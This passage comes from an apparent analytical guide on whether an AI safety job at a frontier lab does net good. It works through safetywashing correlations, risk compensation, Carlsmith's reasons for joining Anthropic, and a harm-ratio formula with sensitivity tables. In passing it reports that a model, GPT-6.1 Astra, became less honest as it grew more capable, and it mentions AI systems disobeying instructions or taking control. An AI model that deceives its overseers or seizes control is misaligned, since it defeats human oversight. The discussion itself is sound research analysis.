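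These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on managers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A researcher several levels below that group can provide evidence but can't veto a release.

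Safety researchers may soon influence training as well. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. If companies adopted this rule, the people who wrote and checked these arguments would affect decisions much earlier. But they would also face pressure to approve the next run, and OpenAI concedes that the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as they are in aviation.

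### Subtracting what the next candidate would have done

In the earlier hiring example, accepting the post added an expected 4.4 units a year. If a year of typical safety work is worth 10 units, that is 0.44 years of such work, or 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 in the formula.

The estimate should also account for the next candidate, who may do safety work elsewhere. If that work is half as useful, it adds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.28 years, and raises the total to 0.72 years. But the candidate who takes the job also gives up another one. If their best alternative was worth 0.6 years of safety work, accepting the company's offer gains only 0.12 years.

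### Safety research that makes models more able

Training from human feedback began as an answer to a safety problem. People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it, so a programmer who writes down a goal is likely to leave something out. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better.

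OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In results it published in 2022, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a similar method, appeared that November and set off the investment boom.

Christiano defended the research on human feedback in 2023. He argued that it was a natural early step toward aligning more capable systems, and that training models on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially. Holding the method back might also have hidden what models could do, making later progress more sudden. His defence is plausible because training on examples was already possible, but that doesn't mean the research had no side effect on capabilities. Even if human feedback brought the AI boom forward by only a few months, the change affected every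 company in the field.

Some safety research also overlaps with capabilities because more capable models do better on the tests used to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the extent of this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

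The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, or 100%. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the middle two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 80%.

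| Alignment benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users vote between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So MT-Bench, which is supposed to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with general ability about as strongly as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

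These correlations show that larger models score better on some safety tests even if nobody works on safety, not that safety research makes models more capable. A hire who raises such a score may only be achieving what the next, larger model would have achieved anyway, which lowers q instead of raising s. A low correlation doesn't prove that the research is useful, since a test can be unrelated to capability and also measure nothing important.

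OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable still and less honest. Researchers who keep a model honest as it becomes more capable are therefore doing something that scaling doesn't reliably do.

Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too careful to avoid research that might speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. The worry is strongest for work that makes assistants follow instructions better, because that is close to what customers pay for, and much weaker for tests that catch a model lying. A candidate can ask whether a product team would want the result and whether a larger model would probably solve the problem without help. Intuition isn't enough to answer these questions, because Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capabilities.

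### How companies respond to safer models

Safety equipment can encourage people to take more risk. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety features by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives the features saved. Most later studies found a smaller effect, but an AI company could respond to safety research in a similar way.

Suppose a company accepts a fixed level of risk from each model, where risk is the model's capability multiplied by the danger per unit of capability. If safety researchers cut that danger by 20%, the company can release a model 25% more capable at the same risk. If it does, it has turned the whole safety benefit into extra capability, and c is 1. At the other extreme, if rivals' release dates determine when the company releases its models, better safeguards make those models safer and c is 0.

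OpenAI's rules resemble the fixed limit. It decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which means the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release, strengthened its safeguards, and released the model once it judged them sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such improvements are good for safety, but they also helped OpenAI justify releasing a more dangerous model.

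Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that, days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its own work, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

A company without good safeguards might not wait for them. It could lower its standards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, and release a similar model with worse protection. If it would have done so, the safety work reduced risk, even though the company cited that work as a reason to continue. Nobody has measured how often this happens. For research on safeguards, a value of c between 0.2 and 0.6 seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

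Research that reveals a danger has the opposite effect. Tests on GPT-6.1 Astra made OpenAI think the model was riskier, and the company became more cautious. For that kind of work c can be negative, in which case the company's response adds to the direct value.

### Whether preventing accidents removes useful warnings

Small accidents can also make companies and governments more careful. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources toward safety. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. If OpenAI's safety researchers had prevented the break-in, much of this might have happened later or not at all.

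Some people who fear a much larger disaster think that routine safety work could be useless or even slightly harmful, because it can prevent minor accidents that would have led to protective rules. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a later catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but also prevents a minor accident that had a 5% chance of leading to rules that would lower it by a full point. Preventing the accident forgoes an expected reduction of 0.05 points, which offsets half of the safeguard's benefit.

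This argument depends on people responding well to accidents, but they may ignore an accident or pass a law that addresses only that failure. An accident can also hurt people, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it will stay small. Accidents help only if somebody notices them and works out what happened, which is partly the job of a company's safety staff. Once AI systems are capable of taking control, a failure could be too large to serve as a warning. The argument is a poor reason to leave known security holes open, but it is a reason to prefer research on problems that ordinary accidents won't expose, or on detecting and investigating failures.

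### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's explanation of his 2025 move to Anthropic is one of the most developed arguments for this kind of work. He thought years of writing about advanced AI had prepared him unusually well to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In the formula's terms, he was claiming a large difference between himself and the next candidate.

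Carlsmith partly agrees with the objection that this is the wrong problem. If an AI takes over, it will most likely be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions might not help. But he thinks that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly written, and that the line between obeying and disobeying will often be unclear. The content of the instructions also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

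Carlsmith also says that AI companies are unusually well placed to study alignment on the most advanced models and publish the results, demonstrate frightening model behaviour, set standards for the industry, and support regulation or pauses. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a significant cost to its business, so the benefits he is most confident of are those the company can provide at fairly little cost.

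Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he didn't stay. Most estimates of direct value leave out this kind of learning, although someone who spends two years at a company and then works for a government or nonprofit may do their most useful work afterwards. Working at a company may also make it harder to speak freely. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for writing about his own work at Anthropic and kept the right to publish on other subjects. He acknowledges that colleagues, salary and shares could still influence his opinions.

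He admits the downsides are large. Anthropic already employs so much of the safety community's talent that the concentration might be bad for the field, and he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction or disempowerment. He believes no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and describes his own best plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He would prefer that no company be allowed to build superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely.

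One reader of Carlsmith's post replied that it reads like a full justification for refusing the job, and that he could do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith judges the objections to be weaker than the first reader does. The post doesn't provide enough information to settle this, because Carlsmith chose not to explain how he compared Anthropic with his other options, which is the comparison another candidate would most need to make. He does say that the chance to do better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave.

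### Putting numbers on a researcher's value

No survey appears to have asked AI companies what they would pay to keep a safety researcher. The closest is a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours of organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It asked how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years, and the average answers were about $7 million for a senior hire and $1 million for a junior one. Only some of the organisations worked on AI, and a few very high answers can raise such averages considerably. A company's answer would also include the hire's value to its products and image, which is different from reducing risk.

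Another approach starts from the size of the field, which had about 600 full-time technical workers in 2025. Suppose it stays that size for ten years and lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. That is 6,000 person-years of work, so each one lowers the chance by about 1.7 in a million on average. With 8 billion people alive, that saves about 13,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations.

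The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. If the field lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, the estimate is 133,000 lives. If it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points and grows to an average of 3,000 people, the estimate is 267. An additional researcher might also achieve only a tenth of the average, because others have already taken the best projects, which would lower the estimate to 27. The top of this range is about 5,000 times the bottom. In Gan's model, an early shift of compute to safety cut the chance of catastrophe by 24 points, and using that figure would raise the top further.

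Measuring the research's value in years of typical safety work avoids most of this uncertainty, because comparing two safety jobs doesn't require knowing how much the whole field will achieve. The next table uses this measure for three hypothetical jobs.

| Job | Years of work after subtracting the next candidate | s | c | Direct value in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher in a popular area | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
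| Researcher who makes a chatbot follow instructions better | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| Senior tester who finds hidden faults, in a post that would probably stay empty | 2.60 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.86 |

The senior tester's job has nearly 60 times the direct value of the junior researcher's, mostly because of what would have happened to each post if that person hadn't taken it. The junior researcher's job does slight net harm, even though the researcher is better than the next candidate, because the side effects are larger than the benefit.

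A candidate can narrow the range by asking what the team's last few projects changed. A team that can name a training run it stopped, or a method now used in customers' models, has some evidence that its work has an effect. The candidate can also ask what happened the last time the team reported bad news, and whether the next model still had the same fault.

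## Adding the effects together in a worked estimate

The direct value of a safety job comes in years of typical safety work, while its side effects come in recruits and dollars. To compare them, convert the recruits and dollars into years of capabilities work, then decide how much harm such a year does. The result is

net value = V − hL

V is the direct value of one year in the job. L is the extra capabilities work that this year causes across the field, measured in person-years. The harm ratio, h, is the harm of one extra year of capabilities work divided by the benefit of one extra year of safety work. If h is 10, it takes ten years of safety work to make up for one year of capabilities work.

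The job breaks even when h equals V/L. People disagree about h far more than about V or L, so it helps to work out V/L first and then ask only whether h is likely to be above or below it. *Dual-useness is a ratio* (2023) recommends the same habit for judging research, instead of labelling each method "safety" or "capabilities".

### Two sets of assumptions

Every input in this table is an assumption. The three rows in italics follow from the others.

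| | Middle case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff hired in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires that the safety reputation brings in | 10%, or 100 | 20%, or 200 |
| Safety team's share of the credit | Half | All |
| *Average recruits for each of 200 safety researchers* | 0.25 | 1 |
| Recruits from one more safety researcher | A fifth of the average, or 0.05 | Same as the average, or 1 |
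| Recruits who are new to the field | 20% | 50% |
| Capabilities work paid for by freed money | 0 | 0.04 years |
| *Total extra capabilities work, L* | 0.01 years | 0.54 years |
| Direct value, V | 0.3 years | 0.1 years |
| *Break-even harm ratio, V/L* | 30 | 0.19 |

In the middle case, the reputation raises hiring from 900 to 1,000. This 11% increase is slightly more than the roughly 9% in the earlier hiring example, where the reputation was worth a tenth of a researcher's pay. The extra safety researcher accounts for 0.05% of the company's reputation, between the earlier figures for a junior and a senior researcher. Of the 100 extra recruits, 80% would have done similar work at a rival. The budget effect is zero because the company has plenty of cash. L is therefore less than four days of one person's work a year, and the job does net good unless h exceeds 30.

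This calculation understates L in one way and overstates it in another. It counts only one year of each recruit's work, although a recruit who is new to the field might stay for four, which would raise L to 0.04. It also attributes the full reputational benefit of one more safety researcher to the hire, even though V already allows for the next candidate. If there was a 70% chance that an equally unknown runner-up would have filled the post, only 30% of that benefit should count. The two corrections almost cancel out, giving an L of 0.012 and a break-even of 25.

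In the pessimistic case, the reputation raises hiring by 25%, from 800 to 1,000, close to the 24% rise in applications that Hedblom and colleagues found. The 201st safety researcher attracts as many people as the average one, and half of those people would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The hire also takes a $200,000 pay cut at a company that is short of cash, which frees $190,000 for other work. If a year of capabilities work costs $5 million including compute, the $190,000 pays for about 0.04 years of it.

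Under the pessimistic assumptions, the job does net harm unless a year of safety work does more than five times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm. That result depends on all of the assumptions together, and the least believable is that the 201st researcher contributes as much as the average one.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, replacing it with its value from the other case.

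| Assumption changed | Middle case: break-even goes from 30 to | Pessimistic case: break-even goes from 0.19 to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value | 10 | 0.56 |
| Hires that the reputation brings in | 15 | 0.35 |
| Safety team's share of the credit | 15 | 0.35 |
| One more researcher compared with the average | 6 | 0.72 |
| Recruits who are new to the field | 12 | 0.42 |
| Freed money | 6 | 0.20 |

How one more researcher compares with the average researcher matters most in both columns. Money matters nearly as much in the middle case but hardly at all in the pessimistic one, because it adds a fixed amount to L while the recruiting assumptions multiply one another. A pay cut at a company short of cash can therefore be the largest side effect of an otherwise harmless job.

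Direct value probably varies more across real jobs than anything else does. Earlier estimates ranged from −0.04 years for a researcher who makes a chatbot follow instructions better to 2.86 years for a senior tester whose post would probably stay empty otherwise. If L is 0.01, the tester's break-even is 286. The chatbot job does harm at any positive h, even if it attracts nobody.

Investors add nothing to L in either case, which is reasonable for a large company but not for a start-up that depends on sympathetic backers. If such a start-up would lose $22 million without its safety reputation, and a famous hire accounts for 2% of that reputation, the hire brings in $440,000. At $5 million for each year of work, that adds 0.09 to L, or nine times the total in the middle case.

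L can also be negative. If the hire uses $500,000 worth of chips that capabilities teams would otherwise have used, those teams lose a tenth of a year of work, and L falls from 0.01 to −0.09. The job's side effects then count in its favour.

It would be a mistake to choose the more likely case and ignore the other. Suppose a candidate gives the middle case a 90% chance and the pessimistic case 10%. The expected L is

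0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.063

and the expected V is 0.28, so the break-even falls from 30 to about 4.5. A small chance that safety hires attract many capabilities researchers outweighs everything else in the estimate. Better evidence on recruiting would be valuable for this reason, even to someone who expects it to show almost no effect.

### Choosing the harm ratio

One way to set h is to estimate the ratio of safety research needed to capabilities research needed. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain modeled a world that needs G more units of general research to build an AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, and F more units of safety research to make that AI friendly. If the general research finishes first, the AI is unfriendly. They concluded that a project helps only if it produces more than F/G units of safety research for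 each unit of general research, so F/G serves as h.

They invented examples in which F/G was 10 and 100. If F/G is 10, a mathematics paper that leaked 0.09 units of general research for each unit of safety research would help, and a rat simulation that leaked 0.17 units would do harm. The middle-case job leaks 0.033 units, so it does net good if h is 10 and net harm if h is 100.

Another approach is to calculate how much time an extra person-year of capabilities work takes away from safety researchers. This example uses the roughly 600 technical safety workers of 2025 and an invented figure of 20,000 capabilities workers. One extra person-year of capabilities work then brings dangerous AI forward by a twenty-thousandth of a year, or about 26 minutes. Each of the 600 safety researchers loses that much time, which adds up to 0.03 years of safety work. If h is 0.03, even the pessimistic job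 does net good.

The two methods agree if safety and capabilities researchers would finish at about the same time. If F is ten times G, a close finish requires ten safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, and each lost minute then means ten times as much lost safety work. At today's proportions, the safety researchers would finish far too late, and one job would almost certainly make no difference. Someone who thinks safety needs much more research than capabilities do should therefore use a high h, because their own work could decide the outcome only if the world first moved most of its effort into safety.

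Both methods assume that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. In a comment below the post, one of its two writers called this probably their most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If people have years to correct an AI's faults after building it, extra capabilities work does less harm.

People other than safety researchers also need time. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* (2026) calls anything that speeds up AI a "force-minimizer" because it in effect removes workers from every project with a deadline, including campaigns for a pause and technology to check how others use their compute. If 5,000 people work on such projects, including the safety researchers, the lost time amounts to 0.25 years of work instead of 0.03, which is enough to make the pessimistic job harmful.

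One reader objected that faster progress also gives safety researchers better AI systems to work with, which would make up for some of the lost time. The writer accepted this for some research, but doubted that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for campaigners to get a bill through Congress, and thought AI companies would find the same systems very useful. Another reader argued that most alignment research has side effects that people have to weigh against its benefits, but that these are often small because companies already work so hard on general abilities. This argument about small side effects applies more to the content of research than to recruiting, since recruits join the companies' own effort.

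Some research also has to happen in order. If a theory needs ten years to mature and dangerous AI is ten years away, hiring twice as many people may not help, but losing a year would mean the theory is ready too late. For someone who thinks this is the main obstacle, an extra year of ordinary safety work is worth very little, so h could be in the hundreds. h is also high for people who think current safety research barely reduces risk. If a year of it does a hundredth of the good most people expect, h is a hundred times higher. Joe Rogero's doubts about safety work inside AI companies would therefore change h, even if Rogero agreed with every number in the table.

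Other considerations lower h. *Project Proposal* (2019) says the best argument for not worrying about a project's effect on capabilities is that somebody else would probably do the same work within about six months. If half of what recruits discover would soon have appeared anyway, h should be roughly half as large. This adjustment is separate from the one for the 80% of recruits who would have worked for a rival, so an estimate can include both. But *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that people should hold claims like "it will happen soon anyway" to a higher standard, because many people profit from advancing capabilities and few have time to check their excuses.

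The following table shows the net value of each job, in years of typical safety work, for several values of h.

| Harm ratio | Middle case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −5.3 |
| 100 | −0.70 | −54 |

A range of 0.1 to 10 for h seems reasonable for someone who thinks ordinary safety research does some good, but it is a judgment. The middle-case job does net good across that range. A reader who is unsure about h should use the probability-weighted average of its possible values, not the most likely one. If h has a 60% chance of being 0.5, a 30% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 100, the average is 11.8, and 10 of that comes from the least likely value.

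### Whether strengthening a careful company does good

Some people would give h a negative value at the right company, so each extra capabilities recruit would count in favour of the safety job. 80,000 Hours argued in 2023 that a leading but careful company could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It could use early AI systems to find safety methods and guard against misuse, credibly warn others if it saw signs of danger, and even buy rivals to stop them releasing something dangerous.

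The guide also gave reasons why faster progress might be safer. It could leave less room for reckless newcomers, and it could avoid a "hardware overhang", in which computing power keeps growing while AI research slows down. Progress would then come in a sudden burst later, and researchers would have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. But 80,000 Hours guessed that losing time to prepare mattered more, and that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful.

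Experts disagree about this too. For *Anonymous advice*, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance capabilities, and it published 11 answers. One expert saw many considerations of similar size on both sides, while another wrote that nobody has a plan for keeping advanced AI from destroying the world.

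Carlsmith tries to judge Anthropic by imagining today's AI industry with and without it, and feels worse about the industry without it. He adds that the comparison could mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does good overall. Even if it does, its benefits may come mainly from having one careful company among the leaders. Making that company slightly larger might add little to those benefits while still speeding up the field.

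Suppose an extra year of capabilities work does 5 units of harm by speeding up the field and 2 units of good by strengthening a careful company against its rivals, where one unit is the benefit of a year of safety work. Then h is 3. In the middle case, the 0.01 recruits who are new to the field do 0.03 units of harm. The hire also attracts 0.04 recruits from rivals, and if each of them does 2 units of good, they add 0.08. Recruiting then raises the estimate by 0.05, even though h is positive. At a company less careful than its rivals, the 2 units are harm instead, and recruiting would lower the estimate by 0.15, half of the job's direct value.

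People who think a careful company deserves to lead should therefore care most about the recruits it takes from rivals, whom the basic formula leaves out. But *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that it can't be good for staff at every company to strengthen their own employer. If staff at three companies all assume that their employer deserves to lead, and the three companies grow equally, none gains a lead and the whole field moves faster.

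Rivals may also respond. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen writes that OpenAI's push to build larger models led Google and others to copy it and compete, and that Anthropic seemed to be on a similar path. If rivals add half a year of new capabilities work for every year that the careful company adds, L rises by half and the company gains only half as much on its rivals. In many estimates, that would be enough to eliminate the benefit of having a careful company in the lead.

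For h to be negative, therefore, the company would have to use its lead to reduce risk, even if that considerably hurt its own interests, and rivals would have to respond only weakly. Trusting the company's intentions is not enough. Carlsmith hopes Anthropic would leave the race if that became the right choice, but wishes he were more confident that it would. Without better evidence, it seems sensible to use a lower h for a company one trusts but keep it above zero. A candidate should also choose h before seeing the offer, because company shares could sway the choice. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now and keep reconsidering.

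### Common errors

Four mistakes can change the answer by more than most honest disagreements about the inputs:

- *Treating a recruit who only changed employer as new to the field.* In the middle case, this raises L from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers the break-even from 30 to 6. The move may still matter to someone who thinks one company is much safer than another, but it needs a separate line.
- *Using an average for the effect of one more person.* Dividing the company's 100 reputation-driven recruits by its 200 safety researchers gives 0.5 each, ten times the 0.05 in the middle case. The break-even falls to 3. Someone who makes this mistake and also counts every recruit as new to the field gets 0.6.
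- *Counting the same money twice.* Suppose a safety hire's pay cut covers the salary of a capabilities researcher who came because of the company's reputation. The field has gained one researcher, but an estimate that lists the money and the recruit separately will count two.
- *Comparing with an empty post when another candidate was waiting.* If the runner-up would have done 70% as much, using the candidate's full output makes the job look more than three times as good. The mistake exaggerates the harm too. If an equally unknown runner-up would certainly have taken the job at the same pay, L is zero and the harm ratio doesn't matter.
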